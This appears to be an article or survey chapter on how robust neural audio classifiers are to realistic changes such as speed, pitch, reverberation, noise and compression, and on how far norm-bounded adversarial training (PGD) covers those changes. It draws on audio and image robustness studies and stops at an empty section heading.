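# Robustness of neural audio classifiers to realistic changes in sound: speed, pitch, reverberation, noise and compression

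## How everyday changes to a recording are written as operations on the signal

A neural audio classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a sound, such as a bird species, a musical genre, the words of a sentence, or whether a voice is human or synthesised. Developers train these networks on labelled recordings, then use them on recordings that differ from the training set in speed, pitch, echo, background noise or compression. A classifier is robust to one of these changes if its labels stay correct when the change occurs.

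A perturbation is a change to a recording that should leave its correct label unchanged. Realistic transformations are perturbations that come from ordinary recording, playback, editing and transmission, and each can be described by a few parameters, such as a speed factor, room size or bit rate. Norm-bounded perturbations are small signals added to the recording, with a fixed limit on their size, and an attacker or a training algorithm usually chooses them to cause errors. The best-known defence against norm-bounded perturbations is adversarial training, which exposes the network to worst-case examples of them while it learns. Whether this training also makes the network robust to a humming fan or a bad phone line depends a good deal on how each everyday change alters the network's input.

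### From the mouth to the classifier

Suppose someone in a kitchen says the word "seven" to a bank's automated phone line. Some of the sound travels straight to the phone, and some reflects off the walls and arrives slightly later. A fan adds a hum. The phone's microphone responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others, and its electronics flatten any peak that exceeds their range. A codec, a program that compresses and restores audio, then shrinks the signal for transmission. If the bank stores the call and someone replays it slightly fast, tempo and pitch both rise.

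A master's thesis from Tampere University, by Eklund (2019), in *Data Augmentation Techniques for Robust Audio Analysis*, reproduces most of this chain in software, in the same order: first the room, then the background noise, then the phone's microphone. With x for the clean voice, n for the noise, h for the response of the room or the phone, and ∗ for convolution (explained below), the recording is

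y = (x ∗ h_room + n) ∗ h_phone.

The phone records sound by measuring air pressure at regular intervals. At a sampling rate of 16,000 measurements a second, a one-second recording of "seven" becomes a list of 16,000 numbers, called the waveform. The waveform can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, which here is 8 kHz. This limit is called the Nyquist frequency.

A few classifiers work directly on the waveform. Most first convert it into a picture of which frequencies are present at which moment. The short-time Fourier transform does this by cutting the waveform into overlapping windows and computing the strength and phase of each frequency within each window:

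X(m, k) = Σ w(n) · x(n + mH) · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

Here m numbers the windows and k the frequencies, N is the window length in samples, H is the step from one window to the next, and w is a curve that fades each window in and out. Squaring the magnitude of X(m, k) gives energy. The last step pools neighbouring frequencies into bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing divides them. A common formula for this mel scale is mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. The result, a table of energy by time and band, is the mel spectrogram, and developers normally take its logarithm before passing it to the network.

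*Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models* (Won, Ferraro and colleagues, 2020) uses typical settings of 16 kHz audio, 512-sample windows that overlap by half, and 96 or 128 mel bands. Each window lasts 32 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 16 milliseconds. With 128 bands, the one-second "seven" becomes a table of 128 rows and about 62 columns, or about 8,000 numbers.

The output varies with the task. A classifier that must choose one label gives each class a probability, and these add up to one. The music taggers of Won and colleagues make 50 separate yes-or-no decisions, since a song can be both "rock" and "guitar". A synthetic speech detector produces a single score, which its operator compares with a threshold. A speech recogniser produces text.

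### Noise and filters

Noise is the simplest of the changes because it only adds. The output is y = x + a·n, where n is a recording of noise and the factor a sets how loud it is. Engineers state the loudness as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), ten times the base-10 logarithm of signal power over noise power, in decibels (dB). To reach a chosen SNR, PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise*, a function in a widely used machine-learning library, computes

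a = √( (‖x‖² / ‖n‖²) · 10^(−SNR/10) ),

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared samples. If the word and the fan recording start with equal energy, an SNR of 20 dB gives a = 0.1, 10 dB gives 0.32, and 0 dB gives 1, with the fan as loud as the voice. Training and test levels mostly lie between 0 and 40 dB.

Some experiments fix the mixing weights rather than the SNR. Won and colleagues mixed music x with white noise n as (1 − α)·x + α·n, with α at 0.1 or 0.4. These values give SNRs of about 19 and 3.5 dB if the music and noise have equal power before mixing. At the same α, however, a quiet piano piece has a much lower SNR than a loud rock song, so the test is harder for some recordings than for others.

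When voice and noise are uncorrelated, their powers add in each frequency band of the spectrogram. On a logarithmic scale, this raises quiet cells much more than loud ones. A cell in which the voice is a hundred times as powerful as the noise rises by 0.04 dB, while one in which the voice has a tenth of the noise's power rises by more than 10 dB. Noise therefore fills the gaps between speech sounds and barely changes the peaks. White noise spreads its power evenly across all frequencies. A restaurant recording also contains clattering plates and other voices, and Eklund describes these passing events as the main difference between real backgrounds and synthetic noise.

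A filter multiplies where noise adds. In each band it scales the energy by a fixed factor |H|², so that Eklund's simplified model for voice, filter and noise together reads

P_y = |H|² · P_x + P_n,

with P for power in a given band. The phone's microphone is one such filter. Eklund cites measurements of three early Apple devices whose responses were nearly flat across the frequencies of the voice but erratic below 200 Hz and above 4 kHz. On the logarithmic mel spectrogram a filter raises or lowers each row by a constant amount for the whole length of the recording. That regularity makes it fairly easy to undo, since subtracting each row's average over time removes the constant. Noise admits no such simple correction.

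### Rooms

The kitchen walls act on the voice by the same mathematics as the microphone, stretched over a longer time. If a very short click sounds in the room, the microphone records the click itself, then a few distinct reflections, then a dense tail that dies away. This recording is the room impulse response, h. Speech is a long series of samples, each of which sets off its own scaled copy of that response, and the sum of all the copies is the convolution

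y(n) = Σ x(i) · h(n − i), summed over i.

A microphone's response lasts for a small part of one 32-millisecond window, so its effect stays within a single column of the spectrogram and only rescales the bands. A room's response lasts for dozens of columns, so it smears the spectrogram along the time axis. For example, energy from the first syllable of "seven" is still present when the second begins.

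Acousticians describe a room's reverberation by its RT60, the time sound takes to decay by 60 dB. Sabine's formula estimates RT60 in seconds as 0.161·V/A, where V is the room's volume in cubic metres and A is its surface area in square metres multiplied by the fraction of sound that the surfaces absorb. A kitchen measuring 5 by 4 by 3 metres has a volume of 60 cubic metres and a surface area of 94 square metres. If its surfaces absorb 30 per cent of the sound, RT60 is about 0.34 seconds. If they are bare tiles that absorb 10 per cent, it is about one second. At an RT60 of 0.58 seconds, the energy falls by only 1.7 dB from one spectrogram column to the next.

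The second measure is the direct-to-reverberant ratio, the energy of the first arrival divided by the energy of everything after it, in decibels. It depends on where the speaker stands. Moving from half a metre to two metres from the phone weakens the direct sound by 12 dB but barely changes the reverberant sound, so the ratio drops by about 12 dB while RT60 stays the same. Two recordings from one room can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and reporting only RT60 does not fully describe the reverberation in an experiment.

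How the room response is prepared also affects the result. Hira's PyTorch tutorial *Audio Data Augmentation* cuts a measured response down to the 0.29 seconds around its main impulse and scales it to unit energy before convolving speech with it. The cut removes the silence before the impulse, which would otherwise delay the speech, and the scaling keeps the loudness roughly constant. The cut also discards any reverberation beyond those 0.29 seconds.

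Noise in a room usually comes from a particular point too. Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) write in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition* that distant recordings typically contain reverberant speech, noises from particular points, and diffuse noise that reaches the microphone from all sides. A point source, such as a fan in the corner, therefore needs its own room response. Eklund reports that in the same study, training with measured room responses worked better than training with simulated ones, but the gap closed once the researchers added point-source noises.

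### Speed, tempo and pitch

Playing the recording faster compresses its spectrogram in time and stretches it in frequency, and the kitchen's echo shortens along with the word. A speed factor α turns x(t) into x(αt), which divides the duration by α and multiplies every frequency by α. An octave is a doubling of frequency and contains twelve semitones, so the pitch changes by 12·log₂(α) semitones. For α = 1.1, the pitch rises by 12 × 0.1375 = 1.65 semitones and the one-second word lasts 0.91 seconds. For α = 0.9, the pitch falls by 1.82 semitones.

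These two factors became the standard pair for training after Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015), in *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, recommended adding copies of the training data at 0.9 and 1.1 times the original speed. They point out that the mel scale is approximately logarithmic, so multiplying all frequencies by α shifts the whole mel spectrogram by a roughly equal amount. This approximation is good only at higher frequencies. With 128 bands up to 8 kHz, a factor of 1.1 moves energy at 3,000 Hz by about four bands but energy at 200 Hz by only about one. Speeding up also pushes the highest frequencies past the Nyquist limit, where they are lost. Slowing down leaves the top bands almost empty, though Ko and colleagues found that this caused no trouble in practice.

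How large such a change appears depends heavily on the method of comparison. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for speech recognisers, scored its distorted recordings with two automatic predictors of listeners' ratings. PESQ compares the distorted speech with the original, while DNSMOS rates it with a neural network. Both scores use a scale with a mean of 50, where higher is worse. Speech slowed to 0.875 of its original speed scored 85.7 by PESQ, slightly worse than speech with environmental noise as loud as the voice (84.1). By DNSMOS, the slowed speech scored 17.6 and the noisy speech 91.4, which is surely closer to how a listener would rate them.

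Time-stretching changes tempo and keeps pitch. One method, the phase vocoder, takes the short-time Fourier transform and puts the windows back at a new spacing. Windows taken every 256 samples and put back every 282 make the recording about a tenth longer. The shifted windows would partly cancel where they overlap, so the method also corrects their phases. It uses the change of phase between neighbouring windows to find the exact frequency ω of the component in each frequency bin, then sets each new phase to the previous one plus ω times the new spacing. The correction is imperfect, and Laroche and Dolson (1999), in *Improved Phase Vocoder Time-Scale Modification of Audio*, describe the characteristic flaw as "phasiness", a reverberant quality with a loss of presence. Testing a classifier on stretched audio therefore also tests, to a small degree, how it handles reverberation.

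The other common method, overlap-add, works directly on the waveform. It cuts the recording into short pieces and repeats or drops some of them. A refined version, WSOLA, also shifts each piece slightly so that its wave lines up with the one before. Ko and colleagues used WSOLA to produce speech at 90 and 110 per cent of the original tempo. Won and colleagues stretched music much further, by factors of about 0.71 and 1.41. Both methods widen or narrow the spectrogram along the time axis and leave energy in its original frequency bands.

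Pitch-shifting combines time-stretching and resampling. To raise "seven" by one semitone, software stretches it to 1.059 times its length at constant pitch, then resamples it so that it plays 1.059 times faster. The word keeps its original duration, but every frequency is 5.9 per cent higher. Tests on music often use shifts of one semitone in each direction, as Won and colleagues did, whereas Eklund's illustration uses six. Basic pitch-shifting also raises the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth, which makes the voice sound like that of a smaller person. When someone simply speaks in a higher voice, these resonances stay more or less the same.

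### Clipping and codecs

If the speaker holds the phone too close, the electronics cannot represent the loudest peaks and replace them with the largest value available, c:

y(n) = max(−c, min(c, x(n))).

The flat tops create frequencies that were not in the voice. A clipped tone at 500 Hz gains energy at 1,500 Hz, 2,500 Hz and further odd multiples, so new rows appear in the spectrogram, but only during loud moments. Clipping often accompanies a change of volume. In a format whose largest value is 1, a tenfold amplification clips every sample that was above 0.1. Dynamic range compression is gentler and turns loud passages down and quiet ones up. Of the four changes that Won and colleagues tried on their music taggers, it did the least harm.

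A codec can be written as y = D(E(x)), where E is the encoder and D is the decoder, but E and D have no comparably short formulas. The parameters are the type of codec and the bit rate. The encoder uses its bits for the parts of the sound that listeners notice and stores the rest coarsely or not at all. At low bit rates, the top bands of the spectrogram are often empty, and faint detail beside strong sounds turns into irregular noise that depends on the signal. *Source code for speechbrain.augment.codec* (Ravanelli, 2023) provides a module that passes recordings through randomly chosen codecs during training.

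Audio datasets treated as clean have often already been compressed with a codec. Of the music collections that Won and colleagues used, MagnaTagATune consists of MP3 files severely compressed to 32 kilobits per second, while MTG-Jamendo's files are at 320. Even the "unperturbed" scores on MagnaTagATune are therefore measured on degraded audio.

### Three ways to test

Each of these operations has the form T_θ(x), where θ stands for its parameters, and experimenters must choose which values of θ to test. Shah and colleagues mostly set θ to values for four levels of severity, as follows.

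| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise (SNR) | 30 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
| Reverberation time, simulated rooms | 0.27 s | 0.58 s | 0.99 s | 1.33 s |
| Single echo (delay) | 125 ms | 250 ms | 500 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Faster speed or tempo | 1.25× | 1.5× | 1.75× | 2× |
| Slower speed or tempo | 0.875× | 0.75× | 0.625× | 0.5× |
| Pitch shift, up or down | 3 semitones | 6 semitones | 9 semitones | 12 semitones |
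| Low-pass filter (highest frequency kept) | 4,000 Hz | 2,833 Hz | 1,666 Hz | 500 Hz |
| High-pass filter (lowest frequency kept) | 500 Hz | 1,333 Hz | 2,166 Hz | 3,000 Hz |
| Amplification | 10× | 20× | 30× | 40× |

Fixed levels make results repeatable and show where a model begins to fail, but they are not comparable across the rows of the table. A reverberation time of 0.58 seconds is typical of an ordinary room, whereas speech at double speed is rare outside podcast players. Even the mildest speed-up in the table is well beyond the factors of 0.9 and 1.1 that developers usually train on.

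Random draws suit training better, and some tests use them too. PyTorch's *SpeedPerturbation* draws a speed factor from a list. In the documentation's example, it slows a fifth of the recordings to 0.9, speeds up another fifth to 1.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. *AddGaussianSNR*, from the audiomentations library, adds white noise at a random SNR, between 5 and 40 dB in its example. When a test uses random draws, its score is an average over the chosen distribution and depends on that choice. Shah and colleagues combine fixed levels and random draws for reverberation, choosing a random room within the level for each recording.

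The strictest test searches, for each recording, for the θ within an allowed range that maximises the classifier's loss (the number that training is designed to reduce). If a classifier is tested at five speeds and fails on every recording at exactly one of them, with the failures spread evenly across the speeds, its accuracy is 80 per cent both at each fixed speed and under random draws. Its accuracy under the strictest test is zero, because the search finds the speed at which each recording fails. The zero figure is relevant when an adversary controls the playback speed, and the 80 per cent figure when the speed varies by accident.

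With one or two parameters, a search can try a grid of values. For larger spaces it helps to follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, which requires differentiable operations. *Source code for speechbrain.augment.time_domain* (Plantinga, Ravanelli and Dumoulin Bertucci, 2020) implements noise, reverberation and speed change as differentiable operations for SpeechBrain, an open speech toolkit. The method is hard to apply to codecs because they round numbers, and a rounded value stays constant and then jumps.

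### Counting errors

Accuracy, the share of recordings labelled correctly, is misleading when one class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 clips contain a certain bird, a program that always answers "no bird" has an accuracy of 95 per cent but an F1 score of zero. F1 combines precision, the share of reported birds that are real, with recall, the share of real birds that are reported, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A detector that finds the bird in 40 of the 50 clips and wrongly reports it in 20 others has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73.

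Detectors that output a score need a threshold. If higher scores indicate genuine speech, a low threshold accepts synthetic voices and a high one rejects real people. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rate of accepting synthetic voices equals the rate of rejecting real ones. It gives a single number without requiring a decision about which mistake is worse, but it can be misleading in robustness tests because the experimenter finds the threshold on the test recordings. If a codec lowers every score by the same amount, the equal error rate stays the same, but a detector in use, with a threshold set months earlier, starts to make mistakes.

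The usual measure for speech recognisers is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a caller says "transfer seven hundred pounds" and the system writes "transfer heaven hundred", one substitution and one deletion in four words give a WER of 50 per cent. Shah and colleagues divide the total errors in a test set by the total words, so long utterances count for more. WER can exceed 100 per cent because there is no limit on the number of inserted words. The recogniser Canary's WER was 205 percentage points higher on accented Spanish than on clean Spanish speech. Shah and colleagues also publish a version that divides by the estimated difficulty of the recordings, which puts the same failure at 700 per cent.

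Reports of an improvement in word error rate (WER) need to make clear whether it is absolute or relative. Ko and colleagues used speed-changed training data to cut WER on a set of telephone conversations from 20.7 to 19.3 per cent, an absolute reduction of 1.4 percentage points and a relative reduction of 6.7 per cent.

### What simulation leaves out

Speeding up a recording with the operation x(αt) shortens everything equally and keeps every sound the speaker pronounced. But people who speak fast shorten vowels more than consonants, run sounds together and drop some altogether, so "seven" may shrink to something like "sev'm". Similarly, adding fan noise to speech recorded in a quiet room misses how a caller beside a loud fan raises their voice and articulates differently. For music, Eklund cites a study in which stretched training data harmed the recognition of violins and female singers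 because it distorted their vibrato.

The convolution model also assumes that nothing in the room moves and that the equipment behaves linearly. In real calls, people turn their heads, and phones automatically adjust the volume and suppress noise as the call goes on. Eklund uses a single response for each device and explicitly leaves out such nonlinear processing.

A further difficulty is that most simulated tests start from a public collection of clean recordings, and a model's developers may have tuned it to that collection. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open speech recognisers on recordings of the European Parliament whose official transcripts contain mistakes. The highest-scoring models often reproduced the mistaken wording although the audio contradicted it, and several still did so after noise and reverberation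 were added. This effect often weakened on parliamentary speech from June 2026, recorded after all the models had finished training. A low WER on a distorted copy of a well-known test set may therefore partly reflect tuning to that set.

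## What norm-bounded adversarial training covers, and how large realistic changes are

The strictest test of a classifier searches for the setting of a transformation that does the most harm. Adversarial training does a similar search during training, but it usually searches over small signals added to the recording rather than over speeds, rooms or microphones. It is designed to protect only against those added signals, so it covers an everyday change only if the change is small enough to be one of them.

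### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights W to lower the average loss L over recordings x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by placing a maximisation inside that average:

min over W of E[ max over δ in S of L(W, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over the data, δ is the added signal, and S is the set of signals that the adversary may add. S is usually a ball, meaning all signals up to a fixed size ε. Two measures of size are common:

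‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δ(n)|, and ‖δ‖₂ = √( Σ δ(n)² ).

The one-second recording of "seven" has 16,000 samples on a scale from −1 to 1. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.002 allows each sample to change by at most 0.002. If every sample changes by that much, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is 0.002 × √16,000, or about 0.25. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 also allows a click made by changing a single sample by 0.25, which the ℓ∞ ball rules out.

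If the inner maximum is low enough for a given recording, no signal in S can change its label. This guarantee doesn't cover signals outside S, and it holds for recordings outside the training set only as far as the training generalises. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) trained six network architectures on spectrograms of environmental sounds. Attackers needed larger perturbations to fool the adversarially trained networks, but with no limit on perturbation size, attacks could still succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

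### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the worst δ, because the loss is a complicated function of 16,000 numbers. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. For an ℓ∞ ball the procedure is:

1. Start with a random δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each sample how fast the loss would rise if that sample rose slightly.
3. Move each sample by a small step α, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
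4. Project the result back into the ball by clipping every δ(n) to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇L(W, x + δ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. The training algorithm then updates the weights to lower the loss on x + δ, as if it were an ordinary training example. For an ℓ2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever δ has grown too long.

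*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used a perturbation limit of ε = 0.002 and a step size of α = 0.0004. A sample that starts unperturbed reaches the limit after five steps in the same direction, and later steps change it only if its gradient changes sign. Repeating the step makes the attack much stronger. The accuracy of a ten-speaker recogniser fell from 99.8 per cent to 42.3 per cent under the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, and to zero under ten steps of PGD.

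PGD could still miss the true maximum, so in practice the guarantee rests on strong experimental evidence and not on a proof. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do no better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were 89 per cent accurate on handwritten digits and 46 per cent accurate on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

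Whether adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean recordings is less settled for audio. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues found that it did, whereas Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, report robust networks with no such loss. Lu's group trained with a different variant of PGD, and the loss also depends on the size of the norm ball used in training.

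### From decibels to distance

Audio engineers describe an added signal by its SNR, and adversarial training describes it by a norm. Lu and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent for the ℓ2 norm. Since power is proportional to the squared norm, SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂), and therefore

‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ = 10^(−SNR/20).

This ratio is the relative size of the perturbation. It is 0.1 at 20 dB, 0.01 at 40 dB and 0.001 at 60 dB.

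An ℓ∞ limit does not correspond to a fixed signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), because the same ε is relatively larger in a quiet recording. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026), attacks with ε = 0.001 had an average SNR of 38.5 dB on ESC-50 and about 35 dB on UrbanSound8K, two collections of environmental sounds. With ε = 0.0025, the averages were about 32 and 28 dB. The 100-step PGD attack of Chen and colleagues, at ε = 0.002, averaged 31.3 dB, a relative size of 0.027.

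Some attacks have no preset limit and look for the smallest perturbation that works. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) ran one such attack, Carlini–Wagner, on five networks that sort sounds into 41 classes such as "cello" and "telephone". It changed the label of at least 98 per cent of the clips on every network, at average SNRs between 45.6 and 55.7 dB. Much louder white noise, at 20 dB, changed only 21 per cent. Another method, which tried to make the network output a particular wrong instrument, had average SNRs between 50 and 62 dB, depending on the pair of instruments. A perturbation at 58.4 dB, towards the quiet end of that range, has a relative size of 0.0012.

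### Everyday changes by the same measure

Any transformation T of a sound x can be treated as adding a signal δ = T(x) − x. If T adds noise, δ is that noise. For other changes, δ is often surprisingly large.

Consider a pure tone at 440 Hz that lasts one second, and the same tone raised by one semitone to 466 Hz. The squared distance between them is

‖x′ − x‖² = ‖x′‖² + ‖x‖² − 2⟨x, x′⟩,

where ⟨x, x′⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding samples. The two tones drift in and out of step 26 times during the second, so the products almost cancel and the last term is close to zero. Both tones have the same energy, which leaves ‖x′ − x‖ ≈ √2 · ‖x‖. The relative size of the semitone shift is 1.41, nearly 1,200 times that of the attack at 58.4 dB.

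A delay can cause an even larger change. If a tone of frequency f is delayed by τ seconds, the relative size of the change is 2·|sin(πfτ)|, ignoring the ends of the recording. At 1 kHz, half a millisecond is half a cycle, so each peak lines up with a trough in the original and the relative size is 2. Sound travels 17 centimetres in that time, so a caller can produce this change by moving the phone that much farther from their mouth.

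| Change | Relative ℓ2 size | Equivalent SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal attack at 58.4 dB | 0.0012 | 58.4 dB |
| PGD attack on a speaker recogniser, ε = 0.002 | 0.027 | 31.3 dB |
| Background noise at 20 dB | 0.10 | 20 dB |
| Volume turned down by 1 dB | 0.11 | 19 dB |
| Reverberation as strong as the direct sound | about 1 | 0 dB |
| Pure tone shifted by one semitone | 1.41 | −3 dB |
| 1 kHz tone delayed by half a millisecond | 2 | −6 dB |
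| Waveform turned upside down | 2 | −6 dB |

The factor of 1,200 slightly overstates the gap, because it compares the semitone shift with the smallest attack that works, and developers train against larger perturbations. The shift is about 52 times as large as the PGD attack in the table, which still puts it far outside the ball. Even tiny changes of speed fall outside a ball of that size. For a one-second tone at 1 kHz, a relative size of 0.027 corresponds to a speed change of less than a thousandth of one per cent, and the quartz clocks in two consumer devices commonly differ in speed by more than that.

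Enlarging the ball until it includes the semitone shift does not work. By the same calculation, two unrelated recordings of equal energy are also √2 apart, so the shifted tone is as far from the original as an unrelated sound would be. A ball of relative radius 1 already includes silence, since δ = −x is allowed. Even at a radius of about 0.71, the balls around two unrelated recordings of equal energy begin to overlap, and a mixture at the midpoint would have to carry both labels.

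### Distance on the spectrogram

These distances apply to waveforms, and most classifiers work on log-mel spectrograms. Measured there, the order of the changes is quite different.

A filter only adds a constant to each row of the spectrogram, so a microphone that boosts everything above 4 kHz by 3 dB makes a change of ℓ∞ size 3 dB. The ℓ∞ ball of that radius contains every filter that changes no band by more than 3 dB. Training against that ball therefore covers mild microphone colouration. A filter that removes the bass entirely lowers some rows by tens of decibels and falls outside the ball.

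The half-millisecond delay barely changes the spectrogram because it is short compared with the 32-millisecond window. Turning the waveform upside down doesn't change the spectrogram at all, because the squared magnitude doesn't depend on the waveform's sign.

A pitch shift still causes a large change in the mel spectrogram. Suppose a flute holds a steady note at 1 kHz, and the level in its mel band is 30 dB higher than in the bands at slightly higher frequencies. With 128 mel bands up to 8 kHz, shifting the note up a semitone moves the peak by almost two bands. In every column for as long as the note lasts, the cell that held the peak drops by up to 30 dB and a cell at a higher frequency rises by about as much. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include this change would also let an adversary erase the note and add another.

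Even at a high overall SNR, noise can change the network's input a lot, because it raises quiet cells the most. In a pause where the recording is 40 dB quieter than the noise, the cells rise by 40 dB even if the overall SNR is 20 dB. Chen and colleagues make the general point that the path from waveform to features is not linear, so a small change in the recording can become a large one at the network's input.

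The value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the representation in which the developer measured it. A ball on the spectrogram also includes many changes that no filter could produce. A filter for the one-second "seven" has 128 numbers, one per band, while the ball allows all of the roughly 8,000 cells to vary independently. Many of the resulting tables correspond to no sound, and a network may use part of its capacity to become robust to them.

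### Outside the ball

A change outside the ball has no guarantee, but the network may still handle it well for other reasons. For example, flipping the sign of every sample in a waveform makes a change of relative size 2, the largest possible between recordings of equal energy. A classifier that takes the mel spectrogram as input still gives exactly the same output for both waveforms.

Designers can build in this kind of invariance, as Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) did for speed changes in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. AI music generators leave a characteristic pattern of peaks in the spectrum, and a speed change shifts this pattern along a logarithmic frequency axis without changing its shape. The detector slides a learned template along the axis and keeps only the best match, so a shift moves the match but hardly changes its strength. Detection stayed nearly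 perfect at speeds between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, a range of changes that no norm ball of reasonable size could include.

Ordinary networks also tolerate many large changes. *SoundVote* (2026) tested an audio event classifier on 200 clips. Playing the clips 5 per cent faster at constant pitch changed 21 per cent of the predictions, 10 per cent faster changed 28 per cent, and 15 per cent faster changed 21 per cent. Lowering the pitch by two semitones changed 28.5 per cent, and by three semitones 32 per cent. All of these changes are very large in waveform distance, yet most predictions stayed the same. The Carlini–Wagner attack used perturbations hundreds of times smaller and changed the predictions for nearly all of its targets, so the direction of a perturbation evidently matters much more than its size.

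Training inside a small norm ball might therefore also help outside it, if it makes the network rely on more robust features of the sound. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) starts from this hypothesis. Geometry cannot show whether it is true, and image researchers had already spent several years testing it.

### What happened with images

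Rotating or shifting a photograph slightly, much like shifting the pitch of a recording, changes nearly every number in the data but keeps the content the same. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10 per cent of the image's width and height. They tried a grid of 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

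| Training method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 1.2% | 6.0% | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training in the ℓ∞ ball gave no useful protection on CIFAR10 and made the digit classifier considerably worse, almost entirely on shifts. The digit classifier's accuracy under shifts alone fell from 89.8 per cent with standard training to 34.1 per cent with adversarial training, while its accuracy under rotations hardly changed.

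Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, widened the comparison to five kinds of attack: three norm-bounded ones, one based on JPEG compression, and elastic deformation. Elastic deformation displaces pixels smoothly, much as time-stretching displaces sounds. Training against strong elastic deformation improved accuracy under that attack but lowered it under the other four. Kang and colleagues also caution that using a single value of ε for each attack can mislead, because it may compare a weak version of one attack with a strong version of another. In a follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), they tested more attacks and found that existing defences gave little robustness to those absent from training.

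The same pattern appears in audio when training uses ordinary manipulations. *DeePen* (2025) retrained synthetic-speech detectors on one manipulation at a time. Training on echo raised the score under echo by 38.1 points and changed the scores under the 16 other manipulations by −2.4 to +3.3 points. Background noise was an exception, since training on it raised the score more under artificial white noise (13.0 points) than under background noise itself (4.1).

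Adversarial training gave contradictory results on images corrupted by blur, fog, noise and similar changes. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues found that a network with standard adversarial training had 29.1 per cent accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, against 39.2 per cent for an ordinary network. Training with Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength improved accuracy.

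Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the size of the ball. Ordinary training gave about 74.6 per cent accuracy on corrupted CIFAR10 pictures. Adversarial training gave 73.8 per cent with the customary ε of 8/255 and 82.7 per cent with ε = 1/255. The corruptions lie far outside both balls, so adversarial training did help against changes much larger than those it used, but only when the ball was small enough to leave accuracy on clean images largely intact. There was almost no gain on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 47.5 per cent to 47.7 per cent with the ℓ∞ ball and to 48.4 per cent with an ℓ2 ball.

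Kireev and colleagues also found that training with plain Gaussian noise can beat adversarial training on corrupted CIFAR10 images. A network trained with noise of one fixed strength on half of the images scored 85.0 per cent, compared with 83.4 for the best adversarially trained network. However, Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, which may favour the noise-trained network. When every training image carried noise, the network became too specialised in that strength and scored 80.5 per cent. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise of a given strength always has almost exactly the same norm, so the noisy examples lie near the surface of a sphere around the original image, leaving the inside uncovered. Similarly, in audio, noise at a fixed SNR of 20 dB always has a tenth of the signal's norm. Drawing the SNR from a range varies the size of the noise and so covers the inside of the sphere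 too.

Training a network on exactly the change it will meet can still make it less accurate under that change. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for a simple linear classifier. In their model, one coordinate of the input holds the true signal, at +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the other coordinates are random. The perturbation moves only the signal coordinate, by up to ε towards the boundary between the classes, without crossing it. After adversarial training, the weight on the signal is proportional to r − 2ε, but the weight on accidental differences among the random coordinates does not shrink in proportion. With r = 12 and ε = 4.5, the weight on the signal relative to the weight on these accidental differences falls to a quarter of its former value. The classifier then makes so many more mistakes on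 unperturbed inputs that its accuracy on perturbed inputs falls too.

The theorem assumes fewer training examples than dimensions. In Clarysse and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR10 with small black squares placed over the images, adversarial training did the same harm with few training images and gave its usual benefit with many. An audio counterpart would be adversarial training with a filter that suppresses the frequency band in which a rare bird sings, when that class has a few dozen recordings.

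### Searching over the transformation itself

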